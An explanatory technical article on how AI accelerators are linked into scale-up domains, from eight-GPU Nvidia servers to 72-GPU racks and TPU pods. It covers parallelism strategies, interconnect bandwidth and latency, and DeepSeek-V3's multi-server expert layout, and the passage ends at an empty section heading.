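# How many AI chips work as one: the growth of tightly coupled accelerator domains from eight-GPU servers to pods of thousands

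## Why accelerators are tied together, and what counts as one domain

An AI accelerator is a chip used for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or AMD, a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) from Google, or an Ascend from Huawei. Large data centers connect tens of thousands of them through one network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. Smaller groups of chips within that network also share a second set of links, which are several times faster. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain, because its chips come close to working as one bigger machine, and they call the slower network between groups the scale-out network. For years the usual domain was a server with eight GPUs. Nvidia now sells racks of 72 GPUs, and Google's largest TPU pods hold more than nine thousand chips.

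Accelerators are tied together mainly because models outgrew the memory of a single chip. An accelerator keeps the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory inside the chip's package, and a 2026 accelerator has roughly 200 to 290 GB of it. A model consists of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Ten trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 5 TB, so a model of that size needs 18 accelerators with 290 GB each, or 25 with 200 GB each, just to store the weights.

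Training needs far more memory because the common optimizer Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, counts 10 bytes per parameter, or 100 TB for the same model. Engineers therefore have to split the model across chips, and every split creates traffic between them.

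### What a model reads when it runs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It first processes the whole prompt in one go, a phase called prefill. Then comes decode, in which every new token takes a full pass through all the layers. To avoid recomputing the earlier text at each step, the system stores two vectors for every past token in every layer, a "key" and a "value", and reads them back each time. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

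2 × bytes per number × size of a head × number of key-value heads × layers × tokens

where a head is one of the parallel units that compare tokens with one another. For Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* works this out at 6.7 GB for a single text of 8,192 tokens, against 26 GB for all the weights. Newer models shrink the cache by sharing key-value heads, but every user still needs a separate one, while a single copy of the weights serves everybody.

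Decode does little arithmetic for each byte it reads, so memory usually sets the pace. A step can't take less time than

(weights + all KV caches) ÷ combined memory bandwidth of the chips

The weights of the 5 TB model need at least 27 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, each of which has 192 GB of HBM and reads it at 8 TB/s. Reading the weights across 27 GPUs takes 23 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 43 tokens per second. Across 72 GPUs, it takes 8.7 milliseconds. Adding chips therefore speeds up decode even after the model fits, provided the chips can exchange their results fast enough.

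That calculation assumes that each step reads every weight, but many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, an example Nvidia uses, has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts. The weights used for a single token are called active parameters, and sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters. A 10-trillion-parameter model with 8x sparsity therefore has 1.25 trillion active parameters.

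Sparsity cuts the arithmetic eightfold here but leaves the memory at 5 TB, since the next token may need any of the experts. In a busy service it does little to reduce memory reads, because tokens from many users go to different experts and together use nearly all of them. Sparsity also means a system needs more users to run efficiently. A B200 working at 16-bit precision must process about 281 tokens together before arithmetic rather than memory limits it, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs*. If the average expert receives an eighth of the tokens, the batch must be about 2,250 tokens.

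### Four ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into strips, one per chip. Each chip multiplies by its own strip to get a partial result, and the chips then perform an all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of model serving, counts two all-reduces per layer, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. The next block can't start until the sum arrives. During decode the whole sequence repeats for every token, as *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) points out, so a model with 100 layers performs 200 all-reduces, one after another, to produce a single token, which is a word or less. Because the messages are small, the slowdown comes mainly from the delay in each all-reduce rather than the amount of data sent.

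In training, the messages are large and volume matters more. Splitting a matrix over more chips reduces the arithmetic each chip does but not the data it exchanges, so at some point the links can't keep up. Arithmetic remains the bottleneck only while the number of chips is below F × W ÷ C, where F is the width of the feed-forward block, W is the bytes a chip moves per second, and C is the operations it performs per second. How To Scale Your Model puts C ÷ W at about 2,550 for Google's TPU v5p using one axis of its links. A width of 32,768 then allows about 13 chips, and for most models the limit is between 8 and 16.

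Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Every mixture-of-experts layer then requires an all-to-all exchange, in which each chip sends different data to every other chip. Tokens go to the chips that hold their experts, and the results come back. The time this takes depends mainly on data volume when batches are large and on latency when they are small. The load is also uneven, because some experts receive more tokens than others at any moment. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) reports that when a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was trained this way on eight GPUs, the median GPU spent over 60% of its expert-exchange time waiting for the slowest one.

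Pipeline parallelism needs much less from the links. Successive layers go to successive groups of chips, and the only traffic is the output of each group's last layer, which moves to the next group. Neither the delay nor the volume of this traffic slows the work much. The drawback is that later groups sit idle until the earlier ones finish, which operators mitigate by feeding in many small batches one behind another. A token still has to pass through all the groups in order, so a longer pipeline adds memory without making any single token faster. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) concludes that, for serving, the only practical reason to prefer a pipeline to separate copies is to fit a large model into HBM.

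Running separate copies of a model is called data parallelism. In serving, each copy handles its own users and the copies exchange nothing. In training, each copy works on different examples, and once per step the copies all-reduce their gradients, the proposed corrections to every weight. Most of this large exchange can happen while the chips are still computing, so its volume matters much more than delay. A larger batch gives the exchange more time to finish, because the arithmetic grows with the number of tokens and the exchange doesn't. For TPU v5p pods joined by the ordinary data-center network, *How To Scale Your Model* finds that about 71,000 tokens per pod are enough to hide the exchange behind computation, and training batches run to millions of tokens.

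*The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a tutorial that AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia organized at the annual Hot Chips conference on chip design, estimates the bandwidth and delay that different kinds of parallelism would require on accelerators of late 2026. Tensor parallelism needs 1.8 TB/s in each direction and a delay under one microsecond. Pipeline parallelism needs 0.2 TB/s and can tolerate a delay of more than two microseconds. Data parallelism can work with as little as about 0.01 TB/s and tolerate delays of milliseconds.

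Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a domain and run the pipeline and the copies across the slower network. In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters and 105 layers, this way. They split each layer over the eight GPUs of a server and gave each server three layers, so each copy of the model took 35 servers, or 280 GPUs. They ran up to 12 copies, and going from 8 to 12 cut the time per step from 60.1 to 44.4 seconds. Perfect scaling would have cut it to about 40 seconds.

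### Bandwidth, delay and waiting

A B200 sends 0.9 TB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, and receives as much at the same time. Nvidia adds the two directions and advertises 1.8 TB/s, which makes many published comparisons wrong by a factor of two. The same GPU reaches the scale-out network through a card of 400 or 800 gigabits per second, or 0.05 to 0.1 TB/s each way, so the links within the domain are 9 to 18 times faster. Even within a domain, though, a GPU fetches data from another chip about nine times more slowly than from its own HBM.

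Bandwidth is only part of the cost. *KernelSight-LM* models the time for an all-reduce among P chips, each contributing S bytes, as

time = fixed delay + 2(P − 1)/P × S ÷ bandwidth

Epoch AI gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds for one common method on a server with eight H100s, the GPU generation before the B200. An H100 sends 0.45 TB/s each way. If a model's layers pass along 10,000 16-bit numbers per token, S is 20 kilobytes for one token and the second term is less than a tenth of a microsecond, so doubling the bandwidth would make no noticeable difference. At 10 megabytes, or 500 tokens, the second term reaches about 39 microseconds and bandwidth starts to matter. With 200 all-reduces per token, the fixed delay alone adds 6 milliseconds to the 8.7 milliseconds of reading in the example above.

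The formula leaves out a third source of delay, the time chips spend waiting for one another. An all-reduce can't finish until the last chip has contributed, and chips doing identical work finish at different times. Devraj and colleagues timed about 300,000 exchanges while training four language models and found GPUs arriving hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an eight-GPU domain, waiting took up nearly 40% of the communication time in tensor parallelism. The slowest GPU varied, so replacing a bad part would not help. Most of the gap came from small variations in how long the same matrix multiplication takes.

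Faster links can't shorten the wait for the slowest GPU, and the wait grows with domain size because the slowest GPU in a larger group tends to be slower. Even with perfect wiring, then, a domain of 72 GPUs is not simply nine times better than a domain of eight. In the statistical model, the wait grows at least as fast as the logarithm of domain size. The model predicts that going from 72 GPUs to 144 would add as much communication time as doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 TB/s would remove. The figures for these larger domains are extrapolated from domains of at most eight GPUs, although the model did predict the variation in a job with 128.

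### Switches and tori

Builders have two main ways to wire a domain. One, used by Nvidia, is to connect every GPU to a set of switch chips, which pass data from any GPU to any other. Every pair of GPUs is then equally near and has the same bandwidth. Since 2022, Nvidia's switches have also been able to add up the partial results of an all-reduce. *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* (Finn, 2026) explains that this halves the data each GPU has to move. But switches cost money, use power and have a limited number of ports. If every GPU has one link to every switch, a switch with 72 ports can serve 72 GPUs, and a larger domain needs another layer of switches or some other design.

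Google has mostly used a torus. Each TPU links directly to four neighbors in a flat grid or six in a three-dimensional one, and extra links join opposite edges so that every row forms a ring. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* calls this design dramatically cheaper and simpler to wire. The grid can keep growing because the number of links per chip stays the same.

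Distance now counts, though. In a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips the farthest chip is 24 hops away and the average one 12, and each hop takes about a microsecond. How much this matters depends on the exchange. How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* shows that a large all-reduce takes the same time on a ring of any length, because every link stays busy throughout and only the amount of data and the link speed matter. Small all-reduces do get slower as the ring grows. All-to-all is harder on a torus even when the messages are large. If each chip has v bytes to send and each ring has bandwidth W, the exchange takes roughly

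v × longest side ÷ (4 × W)

so doubling the longest side doubles the time. Google engineers had noted the same weakness in a 2020 talk at Hot Chips: the links across the middle of the grid can hold up all-to-all traffic. Behind a full set of switches, the transfer time for the same v bytes doesn't grow with the number of chips.

"Chips per domain" therefore means different things for different networks. For a switched domain of 72 chips, it is the size of the group in which any split of the model runs at full speed between any members. For a torus with thousands of chips, it is the size of the pool that can share memory and run large all-reduces over fast links, but the practical group for expert exchanges during decode may be much smaller. Customers also often use only a slice of the torus, and exchanges typically take twice as long in a slice too small to keep the links that join its edges.

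The number of chips counted in one domain can vary, even within a single source. *How To Scale Your Model* gives up to 256 H100s in one all-to-all group in its chapter on TPUs, but 8 in its chapter on GPUs. Eight is the better figure to use because it matches the servers that Nvidia's customers commonly ran. Makers may also count either packages, which are the units they sell, or the separate pieces of silicon (dies) inside them.

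### How far the fast links reach

The size of a domain also depends on how far its cables can carry a signal. Copper absorbs more of a signal as its frequency rises, so faster links must be shorter. Finn puts the reach of passive copper cable, which contains no electronics, at about two meters at 100 gigabits per second per pair of wires, and about one meter at 200, the rate of the B200's links. Longer links need either retimers, which are chips at the cable ends that decode and resend the signal, or optics, which convert it to light. Both use more energy, usually measured in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit.

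| Medium | Reach at 200 Gb/s | pJ per bit, Hot Chips | pJ per bit, Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | about 1 m | about 5 | about 4 |
| Copper with retimers | under 5 m | about 23 | 8–13 |
| Optics inside the chip package | 30–50 m | 5–10 | no figure |
| Pluggable optical modules | 1 km or more | highest of all | 16–22 |

The two sources differ by about a factor of two on retimed copper, and none of these figures is very firm. Finn worked backward from the power ratings of products on sale and borrowed the passive-copper figure from a similar part by another maker. Still, pluggable optics clearly use more power. At 4 picojoules per bit, a B200 using its full NVLink bandwidth uses about 58 watts to move data. With pluggable optics it would use 230 to 320 watts. Over 72 GPUs, the difference is 12 to 19 kilowatts, which the rack would have to supply and cool. Optics inside the package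 would remove most of that extra power, but as of August 2025 nobody had deployed them at scale.

With copper links, every GPU in a switched domain has to be within a meter or two of every switch, so the domain has to fit in a very small space. Packing the chips that tightly is a large part of why such racks need liquid cooling. A torus is less demanding because only neighboring chips have to be close together. Google's TPU v4 uses copper between the chips in a rack and optics only where the grid crosses from one rack to another.

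## Eight GPUs in one server, 2016 to 2024

Nvidia began selling eight-GPU domains in April 2016 with the DGX-1, an air-cooled server with eight P100s. Until then, GPUs in one machine had mostly exchanged data over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a processor and its add-in cards. The P100 was the first GPU with NVLink. It had four links of 20 GB/s each way, for a total of 80 GB/s in each direction. Each P100 also had 16 GB of HBM, which gave the server 128 GB.

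Each GPU had four links, too few to reach the other seven directly, so Nvidia's engineers treated the eight GPUs as the corners of a cube. They ran a link along each of the 12 edges and four more along the diagonals of two faces, which connected each GPU directly to four others. Data for the other three had to pass through another GPU or take the slower PCIe route, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication. With each GPU working on 64 images at a time, Nvidia trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, at 1,513 images per second on the DGX-1, against 1,096 on eight P100s connected only by PCIe. That made the DGX-1 1.4 times as fast. It was 1.6 times as fast when all eight GPUs shared a single batch of 64, because each had less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data.

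In the DGX-2 of 2018, a new switch chip, the NVSwitch, let any of sixteen GPUs reach any other at full bandwidth and without a detour. *NVSwitch and DGX-2* (Ishii, Foley and colleagues, 2018) describes the wiring. Each V100 GPU had six links, which together carried 150 GB/s each way. Eight GPUs shared a board with six switches, and each GPU had one link to every switch on its board. Each switch used eight of its 18 ports for these GPUs and eight for a switch on a second, identical board, leaving two free. The sixteen GPUs had 512 GB of HBM in total.

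The DGX-2 ran two scientific programs and two AI training jobs 2 to 2.7 times as fast as a pair of DGX-1 servers with the same total number of V100s. Only four 100-gigabit network links connected the two DGX-1s, so much of the difference came from avoiding that slow network. The DGX-2 cost $399,000.

Nvidia went back to eight GPUs with the DGX A100 in 2020. The new GPU's links doubled total bandwidth to 300 GB/s each way. According to The Next Platform, the domain shrank because the server's six switches had to work together to match that speed. The domain's memory also fell from 512 GB to 320 GB, although a later version of the A100 doubled it to 640 GB. The DGX H100 of 2022 kept eight GPUs and raised the link speed again.

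| Server | Year | GPUs | NVLink per GPU, each way | Total HBM | Switch chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (P100) | 2016 | 8 | 80 GB/s | 128 GB | none |
| DGX-2 (V100) | 2018 | 16 | 150 GB/s | 512 GB | 12 |
| DGX A100 | 2020 | 8 | 300 GB/s | 320 GB | 6 |
| DGX H100 | 2022 | 8 | 450 GB/s | 640 GB | 4 |

The first and last rows both describe eight-GPU servers, but bandwidth per GPU and memory per domain are five to six times greater in the last.

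### Why eight suited a server

Eight GPUs and their switches fit on one circuit board, so the domain needs no cables. Nvidia sells this board as the HGX baseboard, which other manufacturers build their own servers around, and calls its own complete machines DGX. On the H100 board, copper traces connect the eight GPUs to the four switches, according to *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), a report from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis.

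Short traces also need no chips to refresh the signal, which saves space and power. Keeping traces short was already harder with two boards. The DGX-2's engineers kept the traces toward the second board short but accepted longer ones to the GPUs. For the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and used faster signals, Nvidia moved the switches to the middle of the board to shorten the traces.

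Errors are also rare inside a chassis. Ishii and colleagues assumed at most about one wrong bit in a trillion, so they could leave out forward error correction, in which the sender adds redundant data that lets the receiver repair mistakes. Nvidia added more error correction modes to the H100's switch, whose links could extend outside the server.

Heat also limited how many GPUs one server could hold. The 16-GPU DGX-2 weighed 154 kg and needed up to 10 kW. Its fans blew air over the GPUs first, so the switches got warmer air and needed taller heat sinks. Each H100 used far more power than a GPU in the DGX-2. Patel and colleagues put the usual capacity of an air-cooled H100 rack at about 40 kW, and Nvidia's layout had four eight-GPU DGX H100 servers in each rack. That allows about 10 kW per server, as much as the DGX-2 needed for twice as many GPUs. Sixteen H100s in one air-cooled chassis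 would have needed about half a rack's power.

### The 256-GPU network

Along with the H100, Nvidia announced an external NVLink network that could join 32 eight-GPU servers into a domain of 256 GPUs with about 20 TB of HBM.

Nvidia describes a network with two levels. Inside each server, the four switch chips had 144 links to the GPUs and 72 leading out. The 2,304 outgoing links from the 32 servers filled every port on 18 external switch boxes with 128 ports each. Because a server had half as many outgoing links as GPU links, each GPU had 225 GB/s each way instead of 450 when all eight sent data out at once. That was still 4.5 times the 50 GB/s of the GPU's InfiniBand card.

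Nvidia called the halving a compromise that gave up bandwidth to limit complexity and cost. It hardly slowed an all-reduce, because adding up the partial results in the switches made up for the lost bandwidth. An all-to-all exchange has no partial results to add up, so nothing would have offset the loss for a mixture-of-experts model, which relies on such exchanges.

In May 2023 Nvidia announced a second version, the DGX GH200. It replaced the ordinary servers with 256 "superchips", each of which paired a GPU of the H100's generation with one of Nvidia's Grace processors. This time the bandwidth did not drop between levels. Each group of eight superchips had three switch boxes, and another 36 boxes joined the 32 groups. Nvidia's white paper (2023) lists 132 switch boxes in total and 2,304 optical cables. Each box held two switch chips, so the system had 264 switch chips for 256 GPUs, or just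 over one per GPU, compared with one for every two GPUs in a DGX H100.

Nvidia advertised 144 TB of memory that any GPU could reach, but most of it was ordinary memory attached to the Grace processors. Each superchip had 480 GB of this ordinary memory, readable at up to 500 GB/s, and 96 GB of HBM, readable at 4 TB/s. The HBM came to about 25 TB across the whole system, and this is the figure that matters for running a language model, because reading speed usually limits decode.

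### Why almost nobody used it

The Next Platform reported in March 2024 that nobody, including Nvidia, ran the H100 version in production. Ian Buck, who led Nvidia's data-center computing business, told it that 256 GPUs had been a theoretical limit, meant for research. His account is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's promotion of the DGX GH200 to businesses less than a year earlier. Nvidia had discontinued both versions by April 2024, according to Pytorch to Atoms (2024), a blog about AI hardware.

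Patel and colleagues blame the price of the optics. The 32 servers filled eight racks, which were too far apart for passive copper at NVLink speeds, so many of the links between servers needed an optical transceiver at each end. FiberMall, which sells transceivers, estimates that the 256-GPU network added about 30% to the cost of components. The DGX GH200's superchip was also a handicap, because most customers who evaluated it told Nvidia that one Grace processor per GPU was more than their work needed and made the superchip too expensive.

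Another explanation is that few buyers had work that needed 256 GPUs in one domain. When it announced the DGX GH200, Nvidia (2023) called the eight-GPU DGX H100 the most efficient choice for the many models that fit in its memory. Nvidia claimed a speedup of "up to 1.5x" for training language models and advertised its largest gains for other work. Training a recommendation system with 36 TB of tables ran 3.6 times as fast on 128 GPUs, and joining two large datasets in a database ran 6 times as fast on 256. Models that write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and therefore benefit greatly from fast decoding, did not appear until late 2024.

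There was some demand for larger systems. AIwire (2023) quotes Charlie Boyle, the head of Nvidia's DGX business, as saying that some customers had applications much bigger than the 640 GB of memory in a DGX H100. But Boyle was promoting the DGX GH200 at the time, and he did not say how many such customers there were.

Buyers had reasons to expect a worse deal from the network than 50% faster training for a 30% higher cost. The 1.5x speedup was a maximum, for a 175-billion-parameter model trained on a large cluster, and the 30% leaves out Nvidia's profit margin and the power for the optics. FiberMall also reports that some large customers doubted a separate Nvidia claim, that the H100 version could double training speed for a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

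Nvidia's next step suggests that the optics were the bigger obstacle, because it kept the larger domain and the same generation of switch but dropped the optics. In November 2023 the company announced the GH200 NVL32, a rack that connected 32 superchips through nine switch boxes over passive copper. FiberMall puts the extra cost at about 10%. NVIDIA's *One Giant Superchip for LLMs, Recommenders, and GNNs* (2023) claims 1.7 times the speed of H100 servers in training a trillion-parameter model. Some of that speed-up may have come from the GPUs themselves, which had 144 GB of HBM instead of 80 GB. Amazon's cloud division agreed to be the first to offer the rack.

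Eight-GPU servers outlasted the 256-GPU network. Nvidia put its Blackwell GPUs on an air-cooled board of eight as well as in racks of 72, and eight-GPU servers are still sold and used for training in 2026. In mid-2025 the H100 was still the only Nvidia GPU fit for the very largest training runs, because the new racks were unreliable and their software was immature, according to Podcast Pipeline's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), a digest of a SemiAnalysis report. Better software had also made the older servers faster. During 2024 it raised the share of peak arithmetic in use from 34% to 54% on 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3, a slightly larger gain than Nvidia had claimed for the DGX GH200 in language-model training.

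### What fits in 640 GB

At 16 bits per weight, 640 GB holds at most 320 billion parameters, and at 8 bits it holds at most 640 billion. The H100 was the first of these GPUs to support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The practical limit is lower because the KV caches need space too. If they take a quarter of the memory, the limit is 240 billion parameters at 16 bits and 480 billion at 8.

The weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, take up 350 GB at 16 bits. That is too much for the first DGX A100, but a DGX H100 can hold them with 290 GB left for caches. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads of size 128, and does not share key-value heads. By the formula given earlier, a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest it could handle, needs a 9.7 GB cache, so a DGX H100 could work on about 30 such texts at a time. Training needs much more memory. At 10 bytes per parameter,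 the DGX H100's 640 GB is enough for a model of only 64 billion parameters, and GPT-3 would need at least three servers.

Operators could spread a bigger model over several servers, but tensor and expert parallelism then had to use the slower network between servers. In an example from The Next Platform, a large mixture-of-experts model ran on two eight-GPU HGX boards joined by InfiniBand, and communication took up about 60% of the running time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, so even at 8 bits per parameter its weights are about 30 GB too large for a single H100 server.

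## DeepSeek-V3: one model spread over many eight-GPU servers

DeepSeek trained and ran DeepSeek-V3 on eight-GPU servers anyway, by spreading the model's experts over many of them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how, and is still the best evidence that software can make up for a small domain. The model has 61 layers, and all but the first three are mixture-of-experts layers. Each of those has one shared expert, which every token uses, and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, a sparsity of 18x. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs in 256 servers.

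### The H800 and the export rule

The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that crossed thresholds for both arithmetic and link speed. The link threshold was 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia kept the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but cut NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s each way, to stay below the threshold. A year later the department dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by their arithmetic performance, which ended legal sales of the H800.

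The slower links changed how DeepSeek split the model. DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism in training because it would have been inefficient on these links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives usable speeds of about 160 GB/s for NVLink and 40 GB/s for each GPU's 400-gigabit InfiniBand card. NVLink was therefore only four times as fast as the scale-out network, compared with a nominal nine times in an H100 server, so sending traffic between servers meant a smaller relative loss of speed than it would have with H100s.

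### Training over InfiniBand

DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages. Within a stage, it spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, four experts to a GPU. Tokens therefore had to travel between servers in every mixture-of-experts layer.

To limit this traffic, DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The router scores all 256 experts for the token and adds up the two best scores on each server. It keeps the four servers with the highest totals and picks the eight highest-scoring experts across those four.

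A token crosses InfiniBand only once to each server it needs, even if several of its experts are there. It arrives at the GPU that has the same position in its server as the sender, and that GPU passes copies over NVLink to the GPUs there that hold the experts. Eight experts chosen at random would be spread over 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so sending one copy per server instead of one per expert would save about a third of the traffic. Limiting each token to four servers would save about a quarter of the rest. DeepSeek treated NVLink as 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so a token could have used about 13 experts on four servers before NVLink became the bottleneck.

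An H800 GPU has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its arithmetic. DeepSeek reserved 20 of them (15%) to move tokens between the two networks and add up the results. In tests on 16 to 128 GPUs, this let each GPU exchange more than 40 GB/s, close to the limit of its network card.

Exchanging tokens between GPUs took about as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek scheduled the two to run at the same time. Its DualPipe method feeds small batches into the pipeline from both ends, so a GPU can work on the forward pass of one batch and the backward pass of another. While the GPU computes on one batch, the other's tokens are in transit, and then the two swap. The GPUs have to store two copies of the weights for their layers, but these fit in memory because each GPU holds only a few experts.

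A training step took 19.9 seconds, of which the GPUs spent 2.1 idle in the pipeline. Each GPU averaged 432 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s), or 44% of its peak at 16-bit precision. That percentage overstates how fully the GPUs were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. At 273 billion tokens a day, the cluster could process the whole training set in 54 days.

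### Serving from 40 servers

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. In the original layout, a prefill unit had 32 GPUs in four servers, and the smallest decode unit had 320 GPUs in 40 servers. In that decode unit, 256 GPUs each held one routed expert from every layer, and the other 64 held the shared expert and spare copies of heavily used experts.

The decode unit had 25.6 TB of HBM, far more than the 671 GB needed to hold the model's weights at 8 bits. Each GPU held one expert from each layer, about 2.6 GB in total, so it had few expert weights to read at each step and could use most of its 80 GB for KV caches. DeepSeek had also compressed the caches to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

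During decode, DeepSeek spread the experts over a group of 320 GPUs and made almost no use of NVLink to exchange tokens among them. Each GPU sent tokens over InfiniBand directly to the GPUs that held the experts those tokens needed, as if there were no NVLink domain. The network cards handled the transfer, which left all the multiprocessors free for arithmetic. DeepSeek still used NVLink in the attention blocks, which it split four ways with tensor parallelism.

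A unit this large needs many users, because at 32 tokens per GPU it has to work on about 10,000 texts at a time, more than many operators ever have. It also depends on many network links, and Zhao and colleagues warn that even a brief interruption can slow expert exchange sharply or make a job fail.

The method also works outside DeepSeek. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a version for 96 H100s, built on the open-source serving software SGLang. That version decoded about 2,800 tokens per second per GPU.

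### How much faster a 72-GPU domain could be

Zhao and colleagues estimated what DeepSeek lost by sending this traffic over InfiniBand. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, and that each token goes to nine experts, eight routed and one shared. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. In each layer, a GPU therefore has to exchange

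32 × 9 × 7,000 × (1 + 2) bytes = 6.05 MB

At 50 GB/s, this takes 121 microseconds. Two batches take turns, one computing while the other uses the network, so a layer takes twice as long, or 242 microseconds. All 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second.

They then repeat the calculation for the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs, changing only the bandwidth, from 50 GB/s to 900 GB/s each way. This raises the limit 18-fold, to about 1,200 tokens per second.

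| | InfiniBand | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per GPU, each way | 50 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Exchange per layer, one batch | 121 µs | 6.7 µs |
| Time per token, 61 layers | 14.8 ms | 0.82 ms |
| Limit per user | 67 tokens/s | about 1,200 tokens/s |
| Limit with fixed delays added | 64 tokens/s | about 610 tokens/s |

The last row adds the fixed delay of each message, which the original calculation ignores. Zhao and colleagues measured 3.7 microseconds for a small message that crosses between InfiniBand switches and 3.3 for one over NVLink inside a server. Tokens go out and come back in every layer, so the delay counts twice. It adds 6% to the InfiniBand time. If the delay in an NVL72 rack is like the server's, it doubles the NVL72 time and reduces the rack's advantage from 18 times to about 10.

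The rack also has too few GPUs for the calculation, which assumes one expert per GPU and so needs more than 256. With 72, each GPU has to hold three or four experts per layer. That comes to 9.3 GB of weights at 8 bits, which a GPU with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth needs 1.2 milliseconds to read, so the rack can't produce a token every 0.82 milliseconds at that precision. If 32 users have texts of 10,000 tokens each, reading their KV caches takes another 2.8 milliseconds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that attention usually takes up most of the time when texts are long, and they call the NVL72 figure purely theoretical.

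Processing 16 tokens per GPU instead of 32 halves the exchange time and doubles the InfiniBand limit of 67 tokens per second, but each token costs more because the GPUs do less work for each weight they read. DeepSeek-V3 can also draft an extra token at each step and check it at the next. The draft is right 80 to 90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

Measured gains are much smaller than 18 times. In SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, an NVL72 running DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as eight-GPU B200 servers when each user received 125 tokens per second. Both systems use the same generation of GPU, so most of the gap probably comes from the larger domain. But the benchmark spread the experts over at most eight GPUs on the B200 servers and up to 32 in the NVL72, so it compares the rack with a single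 server. Spreading the experts over many servers, as DeepSeek does, might have narrowed the gap.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) compares the rack with the H100 system that spread its experts over many servers. The rack decoded 4.8 times as many tokens per GPU, or 3.3 times as many without the newer 4-bit weights. Its GPUs read memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100, and dividing 3.3 by 2.4 leaves a factor of about 1.4 for the larger domain and every other difference. The comparison measures total output, using large batches that give the system time to overlap its exchanges with computation. A large domain probably helps much more when each user wants tokens quickly.

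### What DeepSeek asked for

Zhao and colleagues mainly asked hardware makers to merge the scale-up and scale-out networks into one system, and did not conclude that software had made larger domains unnecessary. They wanted a network adapter that connects to both networks and can forward a token to the right GPU by itself. They also wanted a dedicated processor to copy tokens, forward them and add up the results, which would free the 20 multiprocessors for arithmetic. For expert exchange, they suggested that the network itself copy a token to several destinations.

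By 2026 DeepSeek was more cautious about asking for speed. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek's engineers removed the limit on how many servers a token may reach and redesigned how they split the model to keep training efficient. They also wrote a single GPU program to handle experts in small groups, or waves. While one wave computes, the next wave's tokens arrive and the previous wave's results leave. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without it, and up to 1.96 times as fast in work that needs quick responses.

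They also worked out how much bandwidth is enough. Sending a token to one expert and back moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers, and the expert performs 6hd operations on it, where d is the expert's width. The exchange can hide completely behind the arithmetic if

C ÷ W ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

where C is the chip's operations per second and W is the bytes it moves per second. V4's larger version has a d of 3,072, so the threshold is 6,144 operations per byte. Beyond that point extra bandwidth brings little, and DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for this balance instead of always adding more.

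The formula gives only limited support for small domains. A B200 can do about 4,500 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, so it needs about 730 GB/s to meet the condition at full speed. NVLink supplies 900 GB/s, but the B200's network card supplies only 50 to 100 GB/s. The real shortfall is smaller because GPUs rarely reach their peak and sending one copy per server reduces the traffic. The formula is an argument against making links inside a domain much faster, but it still does not show that the scale-out network can replace them.

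### Smaller groups, larger models

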